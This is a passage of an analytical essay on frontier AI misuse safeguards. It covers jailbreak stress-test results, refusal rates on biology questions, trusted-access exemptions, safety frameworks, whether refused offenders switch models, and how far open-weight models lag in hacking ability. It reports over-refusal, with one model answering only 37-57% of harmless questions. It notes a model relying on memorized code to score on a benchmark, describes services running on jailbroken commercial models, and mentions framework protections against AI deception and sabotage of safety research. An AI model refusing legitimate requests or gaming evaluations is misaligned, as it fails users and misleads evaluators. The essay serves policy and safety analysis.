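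Timm and colleagues tested only attacks fixed in advance, not methods that adjust an attack after each response, which take more resources but can work better against strong defenses. They also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. So the results don't show how the two strongest models would do against a patient specialist. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's testers broke every frontier model they tried, though some models took them ten minutes and others several hours. In one six-month period, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. More capable models were hardly any harder to break than less capable ones, so Davies credits the improvement to engineering work. If that is right, a lab with weak filters could strengthen its defenses considerably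 without waiting for a more capable model.

None of the four models in FAR.AI's test has open weights. FAR.AI tested the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro separately in *Security Stress Test* (2026) and reported that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. On this evidence, safeguards differ much more between the best-protected hosted model and a leading open-weight one than between, say, Gemini and Claude.

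All four hosted models now have successors. The security company Gray Swan tests newer models, but it measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts this chance at 2.9% for biological requests to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have even odds of success after about 24 attempts on the OpenAI model and 11 on Google's. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may close the account first. The rate for Google's model is about twice that for OpenAI's, a small difference compared with the gaps FAR.AI found in July.

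Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against the hardest of the ranked models and 11.4% of the time against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, which gives some support to the idea that ordinary safeguards stop many less skilled or less persistent people.

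Labs have begun to look for a common way to describe such failures. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a shared severity rating for jailbreaks, modeled on the scores that security teams give to software flaws. The rating would reflect how much dangerous ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It would help companies compare a narrow weakness in one model with a broad one in another, which a count of jailbreaks can't do.

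### What models refuse when nobody attacks them

The biosecurity organization SecureBio uses BioTIER, a set of 542 questions that biologists wrote and sorted by risk, to test how models respond when people simply ask, as many will. Some questions are dangerous enough that a model should refuse to answer them for general users, and the rest are harmless or borderline. *BioTIER* (2026) compares 52 models and finds that their refusal scores on the dangerous questions differed by more than 90 percentage points. A handful refused almost all of these questions, but most gave a substantive answer to at least some.

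Stricter models can also refuse more harmless questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measures both kinds of refusal. In early November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous questions but answered only 57% of the harmless and borderline ones. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 refused only about 80% of the dangerous questions but answered at least 97% of the harmless ones. A biology student with no dangerous purpose could reasonably prefer Grok.

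The comparison changes from month to month. A week earlier, Opus 5.5 had answered only 37% of the harmless questions. Anthropic had been reducing false alarms in its filters, and the model's refusals of dangerous questions barely changed. Grok 4.7 moved in the other direction, from a refusal rate for dangerous questions of 88.5% in early October. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the dangerous questions to refusing 74% between two earlier rounds of testing. In the first round, the model itself declined them. In the second, a filter outside the model blocked nearly all of the refused questions. SecureBio thinks this suggests that Google added or tightened a filter after release.

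These changes happened without a new model and, as far as users could see, without a new policy. They show that a lab can loosen its filters for harmless questions without becoming much more permissive on dangerous ones. A lower refusal rate is therefore poor evidence by itself that a company has become careless, because it doesn't show which questions the model has started to answer.

### Who gets an exemption

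A filter that blocks many harmless questions does less damage if the people who need answers have a legitimate way around it. SecureBio assumes such a system in its categories, one that would restrict a narrow group of the most dangerous topics, open a second group to verified researchers and leave the rest of biology open to everyone.

OpenAI set up something similar for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company combined monitoring of all users with "trusted access for advanced capabilities", and offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defense. OpenAI has since used the approach in biology. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for that model, which OpenAI built for drug research and other work in the life sciences.

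Since October 2024, Anthropic has required less testing of safeguards for trusted users it exempts from its biological and chemical filters. A model for general access must withstand an intensive attempt to break it, while for vetted customers the company relies on access controls and monitoring. For the strongest hacking abilities, Anthropic went further and initially limited who could use Mythos, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

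When a lab exempts a customer from its filters, safety depends on the remaining safeguards, such as the model's own refusals. In October and November 2026, SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, some with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without those filters rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused more often under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused all along, so the public would not have noticed the problem, but a customer exempt from the filters might have.

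Access rules are hard to rank. A lab with strict filters and generous exemptions may expose more than a lab with looser filters and no exemptions, depending on how well the first lab checks its customers. Outsiders can send 542 questions to a public model and count the refusals, but they can't easily test whether a company would accept a false identity or an invented research project.

### Promises on paper

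Safety frameworks are easier to inspect than vetting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

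The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their methods. But the companies also fell well short of what their competitors had promised. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The shortfall was greatest in governance, where such a framework would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Most frameworks, for example, didn't provide for an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve got no marks for internal audit.

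Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several promised only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues argue that such wording makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or judge afterward whether it kept its word.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it has written. Anthropic received barely a third of the available marks, yet its model withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks a few months later. The marks also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped fixed lists of future safeguards. The company now recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard itself if its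 rivals don't. These changes can improve the company's reasoning and still make its promises harder to check.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, and so of breaking California's new AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework calls for special protections once a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity. They are meant to stop the AI itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and are separate from the filters that stop users from misusing it. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put these protections in place before the release.

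OpenAI rejected this reading. It said the extra protections were necessary only for a model that combined high hacking ability with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out with the model whose release the clarification was supposed to govern. OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule from the start, but outsiders could not have known that from the framework alone.

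The dispute also points to an incentive to keep frameworks vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, so a company that makes a specific promise takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. Stelling and colleagues note that even when a promise is specific, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

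## Whether people refused by one model move to another

FAR.AI found a hundredfold gap between models' safeguards, but this makes the strict labs' work pointless only if the people they refuse move to a weaker model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* treats this as the normal case, describing an attacker who meets a refusal as "unlikely to give up and walk away". FAR.AI tested only models, so this claim about attackers is a judgment.

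According to Williams and colleagues, when a lab lowers its safeguards to match those of a rival with an equally capable model, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if at least three conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | Verdict of Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Malicious users know about the rival's riskier model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it with little friction | Questionable |
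| No complementarities | Using both models together gives them no extra benefit | Unlikely |

They reached these conclusions by reasoning and did not study offenders. Their doubt about awareness also applies to people who have heard of the rival but don't realize that its model, or any model, could help with a malicious task.

Some evidence on these conditions comes from the labs' own reports about people they have caught. More comes from older research on what criminals, hijackers and suicidal people did when someone took away an opportunity.

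### After a refusal or a ban

In mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

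It's less clear that the operation moved to another model. The user's reports mentioned experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that these took place. One account that posted the campaign's hashtag labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. But the user had brought a fairly complete plan to ChatGPT, and the status report largely followed it. An organization with hundreds of staff may not have needed any AI to carry out the plan.

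The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. The refusal probably did little to limit the campaign's reach, because the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

The group that wanted help with chikungunya research also carried on after Claude refused. Both cases involve people with ties to state institutions, who had a task to complete and colleagues to help them, so the cases are weak evidence of what a lone teenager or an angry former employee would do.

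Bans seem to change what offenders do more often than they stop them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how "Stop News", a covert Russian influence operation, returned to ChatGPT a year after the company had disrupted its accounts. The operators now generated few images with ChatGPT and used it to write scripts for short news videos, which they produced with other companies' tools. Someone looking for the least restrictive service would have had little reason to go back to the company that had banned them.

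Scam centers behave similarly. According to OpenAI, they very often respond to a disruption by restarting and changing a few habits to avoid detection. Another influence operation, which OpenAI disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z", shared an operator with one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. A banned user may have moved to a rival, but Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) takes the overlap as a sign that the operator was using both companies' products, perhaps at the same time.

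A refused user can also stay with the same model and ask for something else. When ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests, the developer asked it for pieces of code that also had innocent uses, rather than turning to a rival with looser rules. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave the developer abilities unavailable from public sources.

In these reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can describe people who used their services, but not people who went straight to a private copy of an open-weight model. The companies also don't write case studies about people who gave up after one refusal, or follow a group of refused users to count how many moved to another model. The cases therefore show that some people persist, but not whether they are one in two refused users or one in a thousand.

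### The laxest model or the most capable one

Many offenders go to some trouble to reach strict models, which they would have little reason to do if they mainly wanted permissive ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a trade in anonymous access to the paid versions of leading models. Offenders use automated systems to register accounts, exploit free trials and replace accounts as they lose them. They do this partly to get around usage limits without paying, so the trade doesn't show only that they want the best model. But a person who cared only about avoiding refusals could download a model instead.

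OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT produce short comments and political cartoons about American technology policy. They reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Chinese open-weight models can also write short comments, so habit or quality may have mattered more to these users than the rules did.

Offenders don't always have to choose between a capable model and a permissive one, because many of their requests are ones that hardly any lab would refuse. OpenAI places a meaningful share of the activity it investigates in a "gray zone" of requests such as translating a text or building a website. When every model will translate a message, a scammer can pick whichever translates best. The popularity of leading models among offenders is therefore weak evidence about the smaller group whose requests only a lax model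 would answer.

The most serious case in Google's May report also doesn't show whether people refused by one model move to another. Criminals had prepared a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, and Google Threat Intelligence Group has high confidence that they found and exploited it with the help of an AI model. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini, and it doesn't name another.

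Some services that seem to be unrestricted alternatives run on the big labs' own models. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent AI, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Its customers may have thought they had left the big labs behind. If a lab fixes the jailbreak that such a service depends on, the service gets worse, at least until its operators find another way in, so a strict lab's safeguards limit what this part of the underground market can offer.

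### Several models at once

Williams and colleagues are most skeptical of the idea that a second risky model adds no risk beyond the first. They rely on experiments in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), which found that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe by itself.

Later reports from the labs give examples of real offenders doing this. OpenAI noticed a growing number who seemed to use more than one model. According to Axios's summary of OpenAI's cases, they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the work with something else. Stop News had ChatGPT write prompts for another company's video generator. A Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT for phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other information) also asked ChatGPT which tasks the group could automate with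 DeepSeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that a Chinese-linked group compiled information on individuals with Gemini and other AI tools.

These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem. OpenAI usually couldn't confirm which other models the offenders ended up using, or whether the phishing group automated anything. The combination also didn't make Stop News influential. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, although one of its videos drew 63,300 views elsewhere.

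Combining models may get easier. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that offenders were increasingly moving from simple prompting to systems in which several AI agents work together without constant supervision. Such a system could use a different model for each agent, so its operator would no longer have to switch between models by hand.

A strict lab's safeguards protect the public less than its own tests suggest, because an offender may need only harmless-looking help from its model and can get the rest from an unrestricted one. Loosening the safeguards could still make matters worse by giving the offender a second unrestricted model.

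### When crime moves and when it stops

Criminologists have argued for decades about a similar problem. If the police make one street corner too risky for drug dealers, the dealers may move to the next one. Criminologists call this displacement. But crime may instead fall in nearby places where the police did nothing, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situation, for example with better locks or lighting. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review covers more than 570 separate checks. The table gives the share of checks that found signs of each outcome, as reported in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. The last column adds a rough equivalent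 in AI misuse.

| What the offender changes | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 23% | 37% | Using another lab's model |
| Type of crime | 26% | 16% | Turning from a blocked kind of misuse to another kind |
| Target | 33% | 24% | Choosing an easier victim |
| Method | 22% | 12% | Rewording the request, or working without AI |
| Time | 36% | 16% | Waiting and trying again later |
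| All checks | 26% | 27% | |

The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, however small, not the share of prevented crimes that happened somewhere else. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime was displaced than prevented, on average. Earlier reviews had similar findings. Of 33 studies John Eck reviewed in 1993, only three found substantial displacement.

The figures could overstate or understate displacement. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers coded each check by whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, which is a low bar. But offenders may also have moved to places where nobody collected data, or taken up crimes that victims seldom report. Internet fraud, one of the center's examples of a crime that is hard to detect, is also among the crimes for which people use AI.

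In Jersey City, New Jersey, the criminologist David Weisburd and colleagues studied what happened around street drug and prostitution markets after an intensive police crackdown. The targeted crime also fell in the two surrounding areas. After a similar effort in London, which included closing streets, researchers found little sign that prostitutes had relocated. Many of the women weren't committed to the trade. They had taken it up because it was an easy way to earn money, and they left when it became harder and riskier.

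Whether people switch models depends largely on how hard it is to switch. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, offenders prefer places and methods they know. A new neighborhood has unfamiliar exits and perhaps a rival gang, and even a highly motivated offender needs time to scout it. A new chatbot takes little learning because its text box is much like the old one's. The crime studies therefore probably understate how readily people would switch between hosted models. They are a better guide to what people would do if they had to rent computing power and learn to run an open-weight model, since that also takes new skills.

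### Hijackers who changed their methods

Terrorists are a harder test, since they may care more about a cause than about any single method. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. The economist William Landes documented the fall in 1978, but he looked only at hijackings.

*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) looks at other attacks as well. It uses quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and a method called vector autoregression, which estimates how the number of each type of attack depends on the earlier numbers of every type, and tests whether the pattern shifted when each of six policies took effect. The metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and attacks in which terrorists barricaded themselves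 with hostages increased.

According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article about Enders's work, attackers replaced hijackings one-for-one with other attacks that were similarly complicated to organize. If that is right, metal detectors protected air passengers without reducing the number of complex attacks. They could still have reduced total harm, because a hijacking can endanger a hundred passengers, while a kidnapping may have a single victim.

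The evidence is also thin for how well known it is. A systematic review of counterterrorism research found almost no high-quality evaluations, according to a summary published by Public Safety Canada. The summary reports that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but only that there "may" be displacement to other kinds of terrorism.

Still, a group that could switch from hijacking planes to kidnapping officials probably wouldn't be stopped by a chatbot's refusal, because changing models is far easier than changing the kind of attack. It is safer to assume that organized groups with a lasting goal will move to another model when one refuses them.

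### When household gas lost its poison

Suicide did not show the most displacement in British figures from the 1960s and 1970s, although a person who wants to die seems to have the strongest possible motive and several ways to act on it. Household gas initially contained carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed during this period for reasons unrelated to suicide.

Clarke and Mayhew's *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988) reports that England and Wales had 5,714 suicides in 1963, 40% of them by domestic gas. By 1975, gas suicides had almost disappeared and the total had fallen 35%, to 3,693. Suicides were still increasing in most other European countries.

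These numbers give a rough estimate of how many people switched methods. In 1963, gas accounted for about 2,290 suicides and other methods for about 3,430. If nobody had switched and nothing else had changed, there would have been about 3,430 suicides in 1975. There were about 260 more, or roughly one for every nine of the 1963 gas deaths. The true number who switched could be higher or lower, because other influences on suicide also changed over those 12 years. But if most people had switched, the total would have fallen much less than it did.

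Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, had already found that gas suicides fell markedly among men and women of all ages between 1960 and 1971, as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell.

Total suicides fell less clearly in Scotland and the Netherlands after the same change. Clarke and Mayhew's 1989 paper *Crime as Opportunity* argues that suicides by other methods were rising there at the same time for separate reasons, which hid the benefit. That is plausible, but substitution would also produce a rise in other methods. The results from these two countries make the English and Welsh result less certain but don't overturn it.

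The main lesson for AI is that a delay can be enough to stop people who act in a crisis or on impulse, even when they know of an alternative. Gas was also dangerous largely because it was already in the home. The AI equivalent would be the most widely used chatbot, however lax or strict it is, because a distressed or furious person probably already has it open. A safeguard there could prevent harm even if a dozen obscure models have none.

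The comparison is limited because the alternatives to gas were often more difficult or more frightening, whereas switching to another chatbot is neither. A person who only wants an answer might type the same question into a second app within a minute. The British result is therefore stronger evidence for safeguards that interrupt a crisis and direct the person to help than for refusal alone.

### The risk of being noticed

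Each refusal also gives a lab a chance to notice the person. In the earlier example of five imaginary labs, three strict and two lax, a user who tried them all got dangerous help 66% of the time, but that example assumed no lab was monitoring its users.

Now suppose that each time a strict lab refuses this user, there is a 20% chance that somebody detects the attempt and stops the user for good, and that the two lax labs don't monitor anyone. The order in which the user tries the labs then matters.

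| User's order | Chance of success without monitoring | With monitoring at the strict labs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict labs first | 66% | 35% |
| Lax labs first | 66% | 66% |

Monitoring nearly halves the success rate of people who start with the strict labs, but it makes almost no difference to people who start with the lax ones, because they have usually succeeded before they reach a strict lab. Monitoring therefore works best against people who don't know which model is weakest, and Williams and colleagues question whether people do know this.

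Some real offenders start with a strict lab's model. The chikungunya group tried Claude before the weaker model. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi asked ChatGPT for help and later returned with a report on the operation's progress, which gave OpenAI's investigators evidence they could compare with posts across the internet. They would not have had that evidence if the user had used only a private copy of DeepSeek.

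The 20% in the example depends on detection stopping the user, but closing an account usually doesn't. Stop News came back, and sellers offer disposable accounts so that users can easily replace a closed one. To stop someone who can move between companies, a lab has to warn the others or involve the authorities. OpenAI says it shared technical details with industry partners after the hacking cases in its 2025 report. It recognized the link between A2Z and the operation on Claude thanks to Anthropic's published report, months after its own disruption. Faster sharing would make each strict lab's monitoring more useful to all of them. Without it, a lab may mistake someone whom five other companies have already caught for a first-time offender.

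### Which users make the weakest policy decisive

Research on crime displacement suggests who is likely to move. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals are more likely than opportunists to keep offending, and people who commit crimes for money tend to look for similarly profitable crimes. People driven by emotion are less likely to move once the situation that provoked them has changed.

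A lab that only counts how many users give up could easily misjudge its safeguards. Suppose it refuses 1,000 malicious users, of whom 990 are opportunists and ten are determined. If a tenth of the opportunists and all of the determined users go to another model, 109 people move and 891 give up, so the safeguards have stopped 89%. But if only the ten determined users could have carried out a mass attack, the safeguards may have done nothing to prevent one. For harassment or simple fraud, where many small offenses add up, the 89% is the better measure. The crime reviews also measure success this way, so their reassuring averages don't settle whether safeguards prevent catastrophic misuse.

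The weakest policy is therefore most likely to be decisive for state agencies, organized criminals and committed terrorist groups, if the least restricted model can do what they need. They have the time to compare models and the skill to run one privately. The weakest policy matters much less for people who are in a crisis, angry or just curious. They mostly use whichever model is at hand, so the most popular lab's policy matters more for them.

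Scam centers fall in between. They switch models easily, but much of what they want is translation and polite correspondence, which even strict models provide. Stricter refusals at the laxest lab would therefore barely affect them. Account bans, shared warnings, and vigilant banks and social media companies would probably affect them more.

The labs wrote their lower biological thresholds for somebody with basic training who wants to make a known pathogen, and this is the person whose response to a refusal is hardest to predict. The work would take months, so this person isn't acting on impulse, and anyone who keeps at it that long will probably try a second model. But they may work alone, know little about AI and start with a famous chatbot whose developer monitors users. The evidence on hijackers suggests that such a person would keep looking, and the example of the five labs suggests that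 they might be caught while looking. How long they would have to look depends on how soon a model without safeguards becomes good enough to help.

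## How long a restriction lasts before an unrestricted model catches up

Only models capable enough to help cause a harm count in the weakest-link formula. Suppose a certain harm requires an ability of at least a*. If sᵢ is the strength of model i's safeguards and aᵢ is its ability, the effective standard for that harm is

S = min { sᵢ : aᵢ ≥ a* },

or the weakest safeguards among the models that are able to help. While only one strict lab has such a model, S is the strength of that lab's own safeguards, however lax the other developers are. When somebody publishes the weights of a model that reaches a*, S falls to almost nothing and stays there.

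When a strict lab is ahead, its restriction is effective only until the first less restrictive developer catches up. If a careless competitor is a month behind, the restriction works for a month, even if the best open-weight model needs another six months to get there.

### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, for example to steal files or take over a computer. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026), gave it to a consortium of technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud customers could use it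 only if they were on an allow-list. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority. The aim was to let them fix their code before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations, according to a timeline on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

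On June 9 Anthropic released two successors. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was for everyone and had safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to organizations that already had Mythos Preview.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic then shut off both models for all users. Fortune (2026) reported that on June 26 the department let the company restore Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On June 30, 18 days after the controls began, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted them (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).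 Fable 5 returned the next day.

During the same weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages at the government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). On June 26 it gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The broad release followed on July 9.

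A week later, on July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, Fortune). It planned to publish the weights by July 27. Before it did, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot in a social media post of distilling Fable, meaning that it had trained K3 on Fable's answers. He also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (The Next Web, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (translated in CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

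The dates limit what Moonshot could have done, though they don't settle the dispute. The public could use Fable for only about 18 days before K3 came out, three in June and 15 in July. That is very little time to train a frontier model from scratch, but enough to collect many of Fable's answers and use them to improve a nearly finished model. If the allegation is true, Moonshot probably copied some of K3's ability from Fable and built most of it by other means.

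### Why distillation leaves the safeguards behind

Distillation trains a new model, called the student, to imitate an existing one, called the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and saves the replies. It then adjusts the student's weights to make those replies more probable, typically by minimizing the average of −log p(y | x), where x is a question, y is the teacher's reply and p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that reply. The developer needs an account with the teacher's owner, but not the teacher's weights. Labs often distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper and faster to run (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Distilling a competitor's model is contentious, and antitrust law limits how far competitors can act together to stop it.

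A student model trained on a teacher model's replies doesn't pick up most of the teacher's safeguards, because the teacher's owner runs the filters, monitoring, account bans and vetting separately. Refusals are a partial exception. They are replies, so a student trained on them will tend to refuse too, but the student's developer can delete them from the training data first.

The teacher's filters may still limit what the student learns. Fable's safeguards block help with hacking, so its replies should contain few complete exploits for a student to imitate. K3's test results fit this explanation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 built no exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the best American models built one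 for an average of 20 flaws (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. The results would look the same if Moonshot had given K3 little training in hacking, so they aren't evidence that it copied Fable. But if distillation is the explanation, a strict lab's filters keep some dangerous skills from copied models as well as from the lab's own users. This protection would not last long, because a developer can train a good general programming model to hack without copying another model. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, did this by having its GLM-5.3 model practice security tasks in controlled environments.

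### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding, for each open-weight model, an older closed model that does about as well. It used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require more than ten years' experience in security. The other was a set of simulated networks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Frontier Model Forum estimates the gap at four to six months.

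AISI warned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden improvement of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that spring. The next month, on August 14, Z.ai announced the open-weight model GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that the model had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag with an index of hacking ability from the research organization Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

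| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model or period it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (weights August 2026) | Exploits for V8 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |
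| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Three newer simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays a comparison of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview by a company that competes with Z.ai. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks taken from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

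The length of the lag depends partly on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", in April. Kimi K3 completed it three months later, but only once in ten attempts, when the two best closed models were succeeding six and seven times out of ten. One in ten may be enough for someone who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65% chance of at least one success. Defenders on a real network might notice the failed attempts, and "The Last Ones" has no defenders. But repeated attempts are cheap. A long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

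Memorized code could make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that had been deliberately added to open-source programs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such memory helps less with a program the model has never encountered. However, Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memorized code, so memorization distorts the scores more than the gap between open and closed models. In Irregular's separate test of multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios. Closed models began making similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months.

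Meanwhile, closed models have improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the company's summer model, never did. So a strict lab's restrictions in December cover different abilities than they did in April, and anyone can now download a model with something close to the April abilities.

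### What the open-weight models refuse

If the open-weight models that catch up had strong safeguards, S would fall only partway, at least for users who lack the skill to remove the safeguards. But in tests, the leading open-weight models have refused very little.

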